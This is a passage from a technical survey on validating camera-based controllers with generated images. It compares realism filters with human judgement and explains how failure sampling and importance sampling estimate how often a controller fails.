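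Another approximation compares P with a shorter list of alternatives. Theis finds this in score distillation, which uses an image diffusion model to train generators of 3D scenes. The scenes are blurry when training follows the density of images that match a text prompt, but the method works well when training in effect follows the ratio of that density to the density of images in general. Someone testing a controller could similarly compare a model of real frames with models of known faults such as smearing or missing texture. The score would probably be good at detecting those faults but unreliable for others.

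### Real images under a GAN's distribution

The typicality test has a further problem when the generator itself supplies P. Friedman and Weiss applied it to several high-quality GANs, including StyleGAN-XL and BigGAN. A GAN gives no density to images off its surface, so they added a small amount of Gaussian noise to its output and estimated

p(x) = ∫ p(x | g(z)) p(z) dz

by annealed importance sampling, which moves gradually from the latent prior to the codes that best explain x. They then asked whether a set of N images satisfies

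| (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ) + H | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, estimated from generated images, and ε is wide enough to accept 95 percent of sets of 50 generated images. The training images failed this test for every GAN they studied. In some cases, photographs of house numbers came closer to passing than the images on which the GAN had trained.

This result follows partly from the set-up, because the noise model penalises distance from the GAN's surface, and generated images lie on that surface while training images lie off it. But the distance itself is an empirical finding. When Friedman and Weiss searched for the code that best reproduced a given image, the error was about ten times larger for training images than for generated ones. Given a picture of a heron, a GAN trained on herons returned a realistic image of a different heron. It reproduced pictures of sports cars about as well as pictures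 of herons, and plain single-colour images better than either.

So a generator's own distribution is a poor reference for realism. It can reject real camera frames, and it can't reveal a flaw that appears in all the generator's images, because that flaw is typical of them.

### Filters that testers use

A cheap check is to encode the generated image, decode it again and measure the change. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use this as a plausibility score for altered game scenes:

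anomaly(z) = difference between dec(z) and dec(enc(dec(z)))

An autoencoder should pull unusual inputs back towards familiar ones, so a familiar image should change little when it is encoded and decoded. This check misses unrealistic images that the autoencoder reproduces easily. A blank or blurred frame may come through almost unchanged, and the single-colour images in the GAN experiment suggest that this is a real risk. If the same decoder produced the image, its usual errors will probably come through too.

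A separately trained autoencoder avoids that last problem. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, trained a VAE on the same data as the classifier under test and rejected images that it reconstructed with low probability. They set the threshold where it best separated the real data from an unrelated dataset, for example digits from clothing. On average, 42 percent of the images from three existing test generators were invalid by this standard. However, the threshold depends on the unrelated dataset, and separating digits from clothing is much easier than separating good digits from slightly malformed ones.

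Other filters measure distance in the feature space of a pretrained network. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, used six methods to add fog, rain, snow or darkness to 40 clear-day driving photographs. They fitted a Gaussian to the features of real photographs for each condition, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computed

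d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

where x is now the feature vector of the edited image. They then subtracted the distance to a Gaussian fitted to all the bad-weather photographs together, so that features common to every road scene would largely cancel.

As a second check, they asked three vision-language models whether each image convincingly showed the condition and preserved the scene. AI editing tools beat simple filters on both checks, but the results for night images conflicted. The three models accepted 96 percent of the night images from the two best tools, while the feature distances were at least 65 times those of real night photographs. Ruck and colleagues suspect that overall brightness and colour dominate the features. Feature distance can also miss a small but important error, such as a lane marking in the wrong place, if it barely changes the network's features.

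Some test generators measure the distance to the starting image instead. In *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) move the code of a real image towards codes from other classes. They treat closeness to the original in a representation space as evidence that the image has kept its meaning. They count a changed prediction as a sign of instability rather than a definite error. This is sensible because moving the code of an 8 towards that of a 9 may produce an actual 9.

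Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, check only whether the road keeps its shape, which matters most for lane keeping. A segmentation network outlines the road before and after a diffusion model changes the scenery, and their filter rejects the image if the similarity between the two outlines is below 0.9. The filter catches a road that bends the wrong way, but not an unrealistic sky or a smeared tree.

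That filter addresses a requirement separate from realism. In a controller test, the image has to show the state it was generated from. A flawless runway picture that places the aircraft two metres too far left will cause a wrong steering command, and the fault will be the generator's. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, found the equivalent problem in classifier testing. People accepted 90 percent of one latent-space tool's house-number images as valid, but only 9 percent of those valid images still showed the intended digit, so the other 91 percent weren't classifier errors.

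### Agreement with human judgement

Riccio and Tonella also ran one of the larger comparisons between automatic filters and people. Five test generators produced images that a classifier mislabelled, and 220 people judged them, with two people assessing each image. An image was valid if a person could confidently give it one of the permitted labels. Validity is a weaker requirement than realism, since an obviously edited photograph of a dog is still recognisable as a dog.

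They tested the VAE filter of Dola, Dwyer and Soffa and a second filter, SelfOracle, which sets its threshold from reconstruction errors on real data alone. On images where the two people agreed, the filters matched them 78 percent of the time on average, with a range of 11 to 100 percent across individual generators.

That average looks worse when compared with a filter that accepts everything. The last column of the table below gives the agreement such a filter would reach, calculated from the human verdicts. The first five rows are averages over the test generators.

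| Images | Automatic check | Agreement with people | Agreement if every image passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | VAE, threshold from unrelated data | 67% | 96% |
| Handwritten digits | SelfOracle | 83% | 96% |
| House numbers | VAE, threshold from unrelated data | 70% | 81% |
| House numbers | SelfOracle | 76% | 81% |
| Everyday objects | Either filter | 87% | 87% |
| Edited driving scenes | Road outline (Baresi and colleagues) | 78% | 74% |
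| Power equipment and small photographs | 13 measures (Ghobari and colleagues) | 97% | 67% |

On everyday objects, both filters accepted every image, including some that people saw as meaningless patchworks. On digits, they correctly rejected none of the invalid images, but they rejected most of the images that one tool had altered by brightening the background or covering part of the image, although people could usually still read the digits. The 42 percent of tests that Dola, Dwyer and Soffa reported as invalid may therefore include many images that a person would accept.

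Combining several measures seems to work better than using one. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 13 measures of how an edited image differs from its original, and asked for a human label whenever the classifier was unsure. This method averaged 97 percent accuracy, at least 12.9 points more than filters that used a single measure and the same amount of labelling.

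However, this approach requires a lot of hand labelling. Reaching 96 percent accuracy on photographs of power-line equipment required hand labels for about a fifth of the images, and reaching 99 percent on a public set of small photographs required them for 82 percent. Hand-labelled images count as correct in these figures, so the classifier was wrong on about one in 18 of the small photographs it classified alone. The researchers had also discarded about 13 percent of the power-equipment images because their two labellers disagreed on them, and those were presumably the hardest to judge.

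Baresi and colleagues showed people 108 pairs of driving images, half of which their filter had accepted. On the 87 pairs where people reached a clear verdict, the filter agreed with them 78 percent of the time. It wrongly accepted 3 of the 23 bad edits and wrongly rejected 16 of the 64 good ones. *Physics-Based Benchmarking Metrics for Multimodal Synthetic Images* (2025) reports higher agreement. Its automatic check of whether an object's structure is physically plausible matched the majority of three people on 200 of 210 images, or 95 percent. The human labels also helped to set the check's thresholds, so that figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

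Vision-language models are convenient judges of realism, but there is still little evidence that they are reliable on driving images. Ruck and colleagues used three such models and had no human ratings. Agreement between the models ranged from 0.37 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The strictest model accepted 99 percent of real bad-weather photographs but only 44 percent of the edited ones, so it may have detected flaws that the others missed. *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) reports lower agreement scores for such models on synthetic street scenes than on photographs, which is a drawback here because the images to be judged are synthetic.

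People are the usual reference, but they don't always agree either. Ghobari and colleagues trained their two labellers for about three hours and got a kappa of 0.69. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of people agreed on only about three quarters of the house-number images. The driving benchmark *CoLT-Drive* (2026) got more consistent ratings from five people, who scored 250 synthetic and 75 real images without knowing which were which. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for several raters, was 0.78 for realism and 0.82 for physical plausibility. The camera image also limits human review. With the taxiing controller's 8-by-16 grey frames, a person may be unable to tell a real runway from a faulty one, or to notice a heading error of a few degrees.

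### When the search optimises the realism score

All these agreement rates depend on the mix of good and bad images, and a failure search changes that mix. If a search returned 1,000 failures and only 100 were good images, the road-outline filter would pass about 75 of the good images and 117 of the 900 bad ones. About six in ten of the accepted failures would then be bad, even though the filter's error rates had not changed.

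A search may well produce such a mix, because bad images often make controllers fail. Baresi and colleagues compared three ways of editing the scenery in a driving simulator. The method whose images people rated least realistic exposed the most failures, although its images had passed the road check. With this method, one controller left the road 19 times and had 10 collisions in moderately unfamiliar scenery, but it had no failures of either kind with a method that repainted everything except the road. The researchers suggest that the poor realism may have misled the controllers, but the images were also further from the controllers' training data.

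One apparent remedy is to include a realism score in the search objective. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa added their VAE's reconstruction probability to an existing search, which then found 5.6 times as many valid failures for digits and 1.6 times as many for house numbers. But they used the same VAE to judge validity, and the search kept only images that passed, so the perfect validity rate was guaranteed and doesn't measure what a person would accept. Yeh and colleagues likewise use one autoencoder to generate scenes, make them more plausible and measure the improvement.

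Theis explains why optimising against a realism score is risky. A score used to sort existing images only has to detect the faults in those images, but a score inside an optimiser has to detect every fault the optimiser could reach, and designers often discover its weaknesses only once they start optimising. Using the score only as a filter, outside the gradient, doesn't fully solve this. If the filter wrongly accepts 1 percent of bad images and the search retries until something passes, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 independent bad candidates gets through.

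The final check should therefore play no part in the search. A tester could use an autoencoder during the search and afterwards apply a feature distance from a network with different training data. A file-size correction can also serve as the final check, since it doesn't need a gradient. If the tester changes the search settings after seeing the result and tries again, the final check gradually becomes part of the objective, and the last round needs a new check.

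Human review is the hardest check for a search to exploit, provided people see the images only after the search ends. Reviewers need to see the failures themselves, because a random sample of generated images can look realistic even when the failures don't. *DILLEMA* (2025), a test generator based on diffusion models, included a separate human review of 100 images that the classifier had misclassified. For a camera-based controller, reviewers could see failures mixed with real frames and with ordinary generated frames from the same states, without knowing which is which. If they reject the failures more often than the ordinary generated frames, the search has probably found faults in the generator. The sample need not be huge. If reviewers accept all of 60 randomly chosen failures, the tester can be about 95 percent confident that they would reject fewer than 5 percent of the rest.

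## The most likely failure and the typical failure

After a search has returned several failures whose images reviewers all accept as realistic, the tester may want to know how likely such failures are and what most of them look like. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure, which in a high-dimensional latent space can look very different from the failures that random latent codes produce.

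To collect failures of the second kind, a tester could draw codes from the latent prior, run the controller on each, and keep only those that fail. The kept codes follow the failure distribution. If F is the failure set and P_f is the probability that a random code lies in F, its density is

p(z | failure) = p(z) / P_f for z in F, and 0 elsewhere

Dividing by P_f doesn't change which failing code has the highest density, so the failure distribution peaks at the failing code closest to the origin. Samples usually lie elsewhere, because a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density.

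### A flat boundary in 100 dimensions

In a simple example, a code has 100 numbers and the controller fails whenever the first, z₁, is 3 or more. This number might set the strength of the glare. The other 99 change the picture but do not affect whether the controller fails. The failure set is then a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary.

The most likely failure is (3, 0, …, 0), at distance 3 from the origin. In a sampled failure, z₁ averages φ(3)/Φ(−3) = 3.28. On average, z₁² adds 10.8 to the squared distance, and the other 99 coordinates, which are standard Gaussian noise, add 99. The total is 109.8, so a sampled failure typically lies about 10.5 from the origin.

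| Code | Average z₁ | Typical distance from the origin | Average log density relative to the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely failure | 3 | 3 | −4.5 nats |
| Random code | 0 | 10.0 | −50 nats |
| Sampled failure | 3.28 | 10.5 | −54.9 nats |

The most likely failure scores about 50 nats higher than a typical sampled failure and 45 nats higher than a random code, which almost never causes a failure. Only about 2 in 10³⁴ random codes lie within distance 3 of the origin, so random sampling will practically never produce anything like it. In a flow or diffusion model, its code would probably produce a blurred image.

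The distance of 3 still determines the failure probability. It is the chance that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 3, which is Φ(−3) = 0.00135, or about 1 in 740. With the boundary at distance 4, it would be 1 in 31,600, and at distance 5, 1 in 3.5 million. The number of dimensions doesn't affect these probabilities. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (2015) uses a half-space in 1,000 dimensions as a test problem. With the boundary at distance 3, the density gap in that problem would grow to 500 nats, but the failure probability would still be 0.00135.

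Suppose a tester wants to rank two kinds of controller failure by how likely they are. Each kind has a flat boundary in latent space, one at distance 3 from the origin and the other at distance 4, so the second kind is about 43 times rarer. Comparing the latent densities of the nearest failure of each kind gives the right order. But if the tester compares the densities of one random failure of each kind, the rarer kind will score higher more than a third of the time, because of the noise in the other 99 latent numbers.

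### The design point and the reliability index

Structural engineers have used the distance to the nearest failure for decades to estimate how often a structure will fail. They first transform uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths, into independent standard Gaussian variables. They then define a limit-state function G(z), which is positive when the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails. The design point z* is the point in the failure set closest to the origin, and the reliability index is its distance from the origin, β = ‖z*‖. Broccardo and Royset explain in *Beyond the Design Point* that this index depends only on where the boundary between safety and failure lies, so writing the same limit state with a different formula doesn't change it.

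The first-order reliability method turns the index into a probability. In a doctoral thesis, Chiron (2023) derives it in three steps:

1. Rotate the space so that the design point becomes (β, 0, …, 0). This leaves the Gaussian unchanged.
2. Replace the true boundary with the flat plane that touches it at the design point.
3. Compute the probability that the first number exceeds β, which gives P_f ≈ Φ(−β).

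The result is exact for the half-space because its boundary is flat. In general, the approximation requires a nearly flat boundary and one region that contains most of the failure probability.

A generator's codes are already Gaussian, so they need no transformation. But relabelling the codes, as in Le Lan and Dinh's construction, can change β without changing the true failure probability. Φ(−β) may therefore be accurate for one generator and wrong for another that produces exactly the same images.

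Broccardo and Royset object that the design point only describes the edge of the failure set. They propose adding a mean failure point, which lies deeper inside the set, at the average severity of failure. In the half-space example it is (3.28, 0, …, 0). This point better summarizes how far failures go beyond the boundary, but it would mislead just as much if used as a picture of a typical failure, because averaging has removed the noise from the other 99 numbers.

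### When the boundary bends

Katafygiotis and Zuev (2008), in *Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems*, question the importance of the design point when the problem is strongly nonlinear. *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) summarises their argument that, in high dimensions, most of the failure probability comes from regions with low density and large volume, and the neighbourhood of the design point may contribute little.

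Distance between the design point and the sampled failures doesn't by itself make the first-order method wrong. In the half-space example, they are about 10 units apart and the method still gives the exact answer. But the method uses the boundary at only one point and assumes that it continues in the same way for 10 units in every direction. Chiron similarly notes that design points usually lie outside the shell that holds most random codes, and that an approximation that is good near them can be wrong inside the shell.

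A very slight bend is enough to cause trouble. Let s = z₂² + … + z₁₀₀², and suppose the controller fails when

z₁ ≥ 3 − 0.01 s

The nearest failure is still (3, 0, …, 0), so β is still 3. Moving 3 units along z₂ alone lowers the threshold by only 0.09. But in a random code the other 99 numbers all vary and s is about 99, so the controller fails when z₁ is only about 2. The failure probability is 0.023, or 17 times the first-order estimate. If the boundary bends the other way, with a plus sign in the formula, the threshold for most codes is about 4 and the probability is 0.00004, or 1/35 of the estimate. The two controllers have the same most likely failure, but one fails about 600 times as often as the other. With only two latent numbers, the same bend would change the probability by about 3 percent.

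A second-order method also uses the curvature at the design point. The version Chiron describes multiplies Φ(−β) by a factor 1/√(1 + βκ) for each of the other d − 1 directions, where κ is the curvature in that direction. This gives much better estimates for the two examples, 0.029 and 0.00008. It works here because the boundary bends evenly everywhere. If the boundary were flat near the design point and bent only further out, the method would miss the bending. Measuring the curvature in thousands of directions would also take a lot of computation for a controller that takes images.

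Later writers have mostly agreed with the criticism. Zhang, Xu and Zio (2025), in *A novel deterministic sampling approach for the reliability analysis of high-dimensional structures*, say that the design point and its surroundings become less relevant for estimating failure probabilities in high dimensions. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* takes a milder view, which seems fairer. It says that the first-order method may work well in many high-dimensional engineering problems, but that the accuracy of its answer can't be judged from the method alone. We can't assume that it works well for a camera-based controller, which puts one neural network behind another.

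### When there are many failure regions

The method also breaks down when many failures are at the same distance. Suppose the controller fails when any of the 100 numbers is above 3 or below −3. There are then 200 nearest failures, all at distance 3. A tester who finds one of them and applies the first-order formula would estimate that 0.135 percent of random codes fail, but 24 percent do.

In the extreme case, the failure boundary is a sphere, one of the test shapes in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023). Codes farther from the origin might, for example, add clutter to the picture. If the controller fails for every code at distance 10 or more, the formula gives a failure probability of Φ(−10), or about 8 × 10⁻²⁴, but the true probability is 48 percent.

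Suppose an image generator's pictures are so blurred within distance 5 of the origin that the controller always fails there. The most likely failure is then the zero code, although random codes almost never fall in this region. The first-order method normally assumes that the origin is safe, which is reasonable for a bridge under average load but not for an image generator, so a tester should run the controller on the zero code before interpreting any distance.

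Even when the distance is meaningful, a search may not find the smallest one. In *Is it time to adjust the sails?*, Breitung gives a two-dimensional example with failure regions on opposite sides of the origin, which by his formulas begin at distances 5 and 6. He tests subset simulation, a method that approaches failure through a series of easier thresholds. From the origin, the safety margin shrinks towards the farther region, so the method converges on that region and misses the nearer one, which is several hundred times as probable. Breitung recommends restarting the search from many random points, or searching a series of spheres of different sizes from scratch.

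### Reporting a distance and a sample

A report of discovered failures therefore needs both the smallest distance found and pictures from several codes drawn from the failure distribution. The smallest distance is an upper bound on how far the failure set is from the origin, because a better search might find a closer failure. The pictures are needed because the distance gives little information about what failures look like. If a report shows only the picture from the most likely failure, engineers may try to fix the controller's response to a blurred image that the generator would almost never produce.

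A tester can also check, with little computation, whether the boundary near the most likely failure is a good guide to the rest. The tester keeps the direction of that failure's code, replaces everything perpendicular to it with fresh Gaussian noise, and then changes the component along the original direction until the controller begins to fail. For the half-space, failure always begins at 3. For the two bent boundaries, it begins at about 2 or about 4, which shows that the distance of 3 was misleading. Line sampling, one of the estimation methods that Chiron reviews, uses the same procedure. With 200 equally near regions, though, a tester who checks only one direction could still miss most of the others.

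### Sampling failures with a diffusion model

Drawing from the failure distribution by trial and error is slow. At a failure probability of 0.00135, finding one failure takes about 740 simulations on average, and good controllers fail much less often. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* that sampling the distribution directly isn't possible because nobody knows the failure set in advance.

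They replace the sharp condition "the controller fails" with a smooth score S(z) that is higher for codes closer to failure, and sample from a distribution proportional to p(z) exp(bS(z)), where b sets the strength of the tilt. Min and colleagues used the same kind of distribution for image rewards. In the half-space example with S(z) = z₁ and b = 3, this distribution is the original Gaussian with its centre moved to (3, 0, …, 0). Its samples have a typical length of about 10.4, and half of them fail. The failing samples lie slightly too far into the failure region, with an average z₁ of 3.8 instead of 3.28, so the tester would have to reweight them to recover the failure distribution.

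Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, train a diffusion model to generate the failures. Their method, DiFS, works with disturbances such as sensor errors. The model takes a desired safety margin as an extra input, and training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw disturbances from their known distribution, simulate each one, and train the model on the disturbances and the resulting safety margins.
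2. Ask the model for new disturbances with margins between the current threshold and failure, and simulate those too.
3. Lower the threshold to a margin that a fixed share of the new samples reach, 30 or 50 percent in their experiments.
4. Retrain on every sample so far that is below the threshold, and repeat until the threshold reaches failure.

The training doesn't reweight samples to correct for errors in the model, so it doesn't guarantee the right distribution. Delecki and colleagues therefore compared the results with 1,000 real samples from the failure distribution, which they collected by brute force. Collecting them for a simulated lunar lander took 2 billion runs, equivalent to 520 days on one processor core.

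The table compares DiFS with adaptive stress testing and with the cross-entropy method, which here fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the failures. It gives density and coverage for each method. Density is high when the generated failures lie where true failures are common, and coverage is the share of true failures that have a generated failure nearby.

| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Samples that fail |
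|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander, 400 numbers | DiFS | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| Lunar lander | Adaptive stress testing | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| Lunar lander | Cross-entropy method | none | none | 0% |
| F-16 autopilot, 1,200 numbers | DiFS | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
| F-16 autopilot | Adaptive stress testing | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |
| F-16 autopilot | Cross-entropy method | 0.74 | 0.34 | 42% |

Adaptive stress testing found lander failures more reliably than DiFS did, but the failures it found were nearly all alike. This is expected of a method that looks for the single most likely failure, so its low coverage isn't a defect if that failure is what the tester wants.

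Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure but may not find it. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing and DiFS to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the methods add errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Ordinary random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs, which is compatible with a failure probability of up to about 0.15 percent. After training, adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6 percent of 300 runs and DiFS in about 3 percent.

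The collisions from adaptive stress testing had an average log density of −2,870, compared with −1,491 for those from DiFS. The most likely failure would score at least as high as any sampled failure, so the search had stopped far short of it. Warner and colleagues noticed part of the reason. A collision required errors to the left, but the search first added unnecessary errors to the right. "Most likely" in a report of this kind may therefore describe the aim of the search rather than its result.

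DiFS produced only nine collisions in that test. By Warner and colleagues' criterion, the truck's brakes could not have prevented four of them, and the other five were planner faults. With so few collisions, and none from random sampling to compare them with, it's hard to know how well they represent the true failure distribution.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They extended DiFS to generate failures for any starting positions and speeds of two cars at a crossroads, with one model for each road the other car might arrive from. When the other car came from the south, random sensor errors caused a collision in about one in 700,000 runs, while 21 percent of the diffusion model's samples caused one. The model covered 80 percent of the true failures, and the cross-entropy method found none.

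The gains were smaller for the other three roads. Between 0.5 and 1.6 percent of the model's samples caused a collision, so the tester still had to simulate and discard nearly all of them. Coverage ranged from 43 to 90 percent, about twice that of the cross-entropy method in each case. The cross-entropy method produced collisions more often than the diffusion model on the road from the north (1.3 percent of the time against 0.5 percent), but those collisions were of fewer kinds.

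A follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025), compresses the sampler's 1,000 denoising steps into one, so that a car can generate possible failures while driving and plan a path around them. In simulation, this planner had fewer collisions and delays than a standard controller. The researchers also tried to train a single model for all four roads, but failures from the north soon dominated the training data and the model underrepresented the others. Some of that imbalance was already in the failure distribution, since collisions from the north were about 500 times as common as those from the south. A tester who also wants to see rare kinds of failure has to sample each situation separately.

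All these experiments used sensor errors or similar disturbances, not latent codes. The method should carry over to a generator, because it only needs a distribution to draw from and a simulator that returns a safety margin. The runway VAE's 8-number code would be easy to handle. Even if the tester redrew it for each of 100 frames, that would make 800 numbers, fewer than the 1,200 that Delecki and colleagues tried. The driving video model has far more, with 921,600 noise numbers, and each simulation would require generating a video.

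## Estimating the failure probability by importance sampling

A sample from the failure distribution shows a tester what failures look like, but not how often they happen. That rate is P_f, the probability that a random latent code makes the controller fail:

P_f = ∫ 1_F(z) p(z) dz

Here p(z) is the latent density, and 1_F(z) equals 1 for codes in the failure set and 0 otherwise. If the tester redraws the code at every frame, z is all the codes of a run joined together. z can also include a random starting position. The latent density did poorly as a score for single failures, but it is the right quantity here because the integral adds up probability over whole regions of codes.

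### Plain Monte Carlo

The direct method is to draw N codes from the prior, run the controller on each, and report the share that fail. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals P_f. Kruse and colleagues give its relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true value, as

√((1 − P_f) / (N P_f))

For rare failures, the relative error depends almost entirely on N P_f, the expected number of failures. Reducing it to 10 percent requires about 100 failures. In the half-space example, where the controller fails if the first latent number is 3 or more, P_f is 0.00135, so 100 failures take about 74,000 runs, or 51 days at one minute per run.

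If none of the N runs fails, P_f is below about 3/N with 95 percent confidence. Julian and colleagues ran 400 taxiing simulations without a failure, which rules out only failure probabilities above roughly 0.75 percent.

The number of latent dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, so plain Monte Carlo is as accurate with 921,600 dimensions as with two. This isn't true of any of the faster methods below.

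### Weighting the samples

Importance sampling draws codes from a different distribution, the proposal q, under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the integral gives

P_f = ∫ 1_F(z) (p(z)/q(z)) q(z) dz

This is an average over codes drawn from q, so the tester can estimate it by

P̂_f = (1/N) Σ 1_F(zᵢ) w(zᵢ), with w(z) = p(z)/q(z)

If the proposal produces a failing code 100 times as often as the prior would, that code counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased as long as the proposal can produce every failing code that the prior can.

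How much this helps depends on q. Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation*, write the variance of the estimate as

(1/N) (E_q[1_F(z) w(z)²] − P_f²)

where E_q is an average over the proposal. The variance is zero if q is the failure distribution, 1_F(z) p(z)/P_f. Every sample then fails and every weight equals P_f, so a single run gives the exact answer, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because calculating its density requires the unknown P_f. It does tell the tester what to aim for.

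In the half-space example, a good proposal is the tilted prior described earlier, with its centre at the most likely failure, (3, 0, …, 0). The other 99 numbers have the same distribution under p and q, so they cancel in the weight:

w(z) = exp(−3z₁ + 4.5)

A code exactly on the boundary has a weight of 0.011, and a code with z₁ = 4 has a weight of 0.0006. For a boundary at distance β and a proposal shifted by β, the relative variance of a single sample is

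e^(β²) Φ(−2β) / Φ(−β)² − 1

With β = 3 this is 3.39, so a relative error of 10 percent takes about 340 runs. The advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows quickly as failures become rarer:

| Distance β | Failure probability | Plain runs for 10% error | Shifted runs for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 74,000 | 340 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 million | 450 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 350 million | 570 |

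The most likely failure is useful for importance sampling even if its own image is blurry. The proposal distribution keeps the ordinary noise in the other 99 latent coordinates, so the generator should handle its samples well.

### Why the generator's Jacobian drops out

Comparing image densities required the Jacobian of the generator, which is impractically large for a video model. Importance sampling doesn't need the Jacobian because each weight is the ratio of two densities at the same code. The generator stretches space around that code by the same factor whichever distribution the code came from, so the factor would cancel if the tester rewrote both densities in image space. The method also works for a GAN that maps two different codes to the same image, since the integral is over codes.

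Relabelling the latent space also leaves the estimate unchanged, provided the tester relabels the proposal along with the codes, because every importance weight then stays the same. This holds even for the construction of Le Lan and Dinh, which could completely change the density of an individual failure.

With the uniform latent codes that Ma and colleagues describe as typical, the prior density can't rank failures, but it can still be used to estimate their probability, because the weight is a constant divided by q(z). The tester has to use the prior whose failure rate they want to know. When Katz and colleagues restricted their two latent numbers to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, they kept 64 percent of the original codes, and an estimate over that range would describe only those.

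### The cross-entropy method

A tester usually doesn't know where the failures are, so the proposal has to be learned. The cross-entropy method does this by approaching failure in stages. In the standard version that Uribe and colleagues describe, the tester takes these steps:

1. Use the prior as the first proposal. Draw N codes, run the controller on each, and record the safety margin, which is zero or negative for a failure.
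2. Set a provisional threshold so that a fixed share of the codes, usually between 1 and 10 percent, falls below it.
3. Fit a new proposal to those codes, weighting each by p(z)/q(z). For a Gaussian, this means computing a weighted mean and covariance.
4. Draw N codes from the new proposal and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero.
5. Draw a final set of codes from the last proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

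The fit in step 3 minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ideal proposal for the current threshold, within the family of distributions the tester has chosen.

The half-space example needs only two rounds if the tester keeps 10 percent of the codes and adjusts only the proposal's centre. In the first round, the kept codes have z₁ above 1.28, with an average of 1.76. The centre moves to that average, and a tenth of the new samples have z₁ above 3.04, which is past the failure boundary. The second fit uses all the failing codes and moves the centre to 3.28, the average of z₁ in the failure distribution. With 1,000 runs per round and 1,000 for the final estimate, the procedure takes 3,000 runs and has a relative error of about 6 percent. Plain Monte Carlo would need more than 200,000 runs for the same accuracy.

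Step 3 throws away at least 90 percent of the runs. An improved version replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth function of the margin, such as Φ(−margin/s), so that every run contributes to the fit. This function approaches the original failure condition as s approaches zero, so the tester lowers s each round, by an amount that keeps the weights from becoming too uneven.

### Sequential importance sampling

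Sequential importance sampling also moves towards failure in stages, but it keeps a population of codes instead of fitting a formula to them. The population starts as a random sample from the prior. Each stage uses a distribution that favours failures slightly more than the current one. The tester weights each code by how much more probable it is under the new distribution than under the current one, then resamples, copying codes with large weights and dropping codes with small ones.

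Resampling leaves many identical copies of some codes, so the tester moves each code by a few random steps that preserve the current distribution. For a Gaussian prior, the step can shrink the code slightly and add fresh noise, like the Langevin step of Min and colleagues without its reward term. The tester then keeps or rejects the new code using a rule that corrects for the failure condition.

The estimate of P_f is the product of the average weights from all the stages. If the stages use sharp thresholds, the method becomes subset simulation, and each average weight is the share of codes that pass the next threshold. In the half-space example, thresholds at 1.28, 2.33 and 3 give 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.00135.

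The population can take any shape, so the tester doesn't have to assume a form for the failure distribution, such as two Gaussian clusters. Sequential sampling takes more controller runs, though, because every random step needs one. In Kruse and colleagues' experiments, described below, it used about twice as many samples as cross-entropy in latent space.

### Weight collapse

Both methods look cheap in low dimensions. With a long latent code, small errors in the proposal multiply.

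Suppose the tester shifts the half-space proposal correctly but makes it 10 percent too narrow in each of the 99 directions that do not affect failure. Each direction multiplies the average squared weight by 1.029. Together they multiply it by 16, and the tester needs about 7,100 runs instead of 340. For Stable Diffusion, which uses 16,384 numbers, the factor is about 10²⁰¹. If the proposal is only 1 percent too narrow, the factor is 29 for Stable Diffusion and about 10⁸² for the driving video model, which uses 921,600 numbers.

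A common warning sign is the effective sample size,

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

which equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls to 1 when a single weight outweighs the rest. If the sum runs over failing codes only, 1,000 runs with the correct half-space proposal have an effective sample size of about 230. With the proposal that is 10 percent too narrow in 99 directions, it drops to about 14.

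Collapse usually makes a controller look safer than it is. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, but its average depends on rare samples with very large weights. Most experiments include none of these samples, so their estimates are too low.

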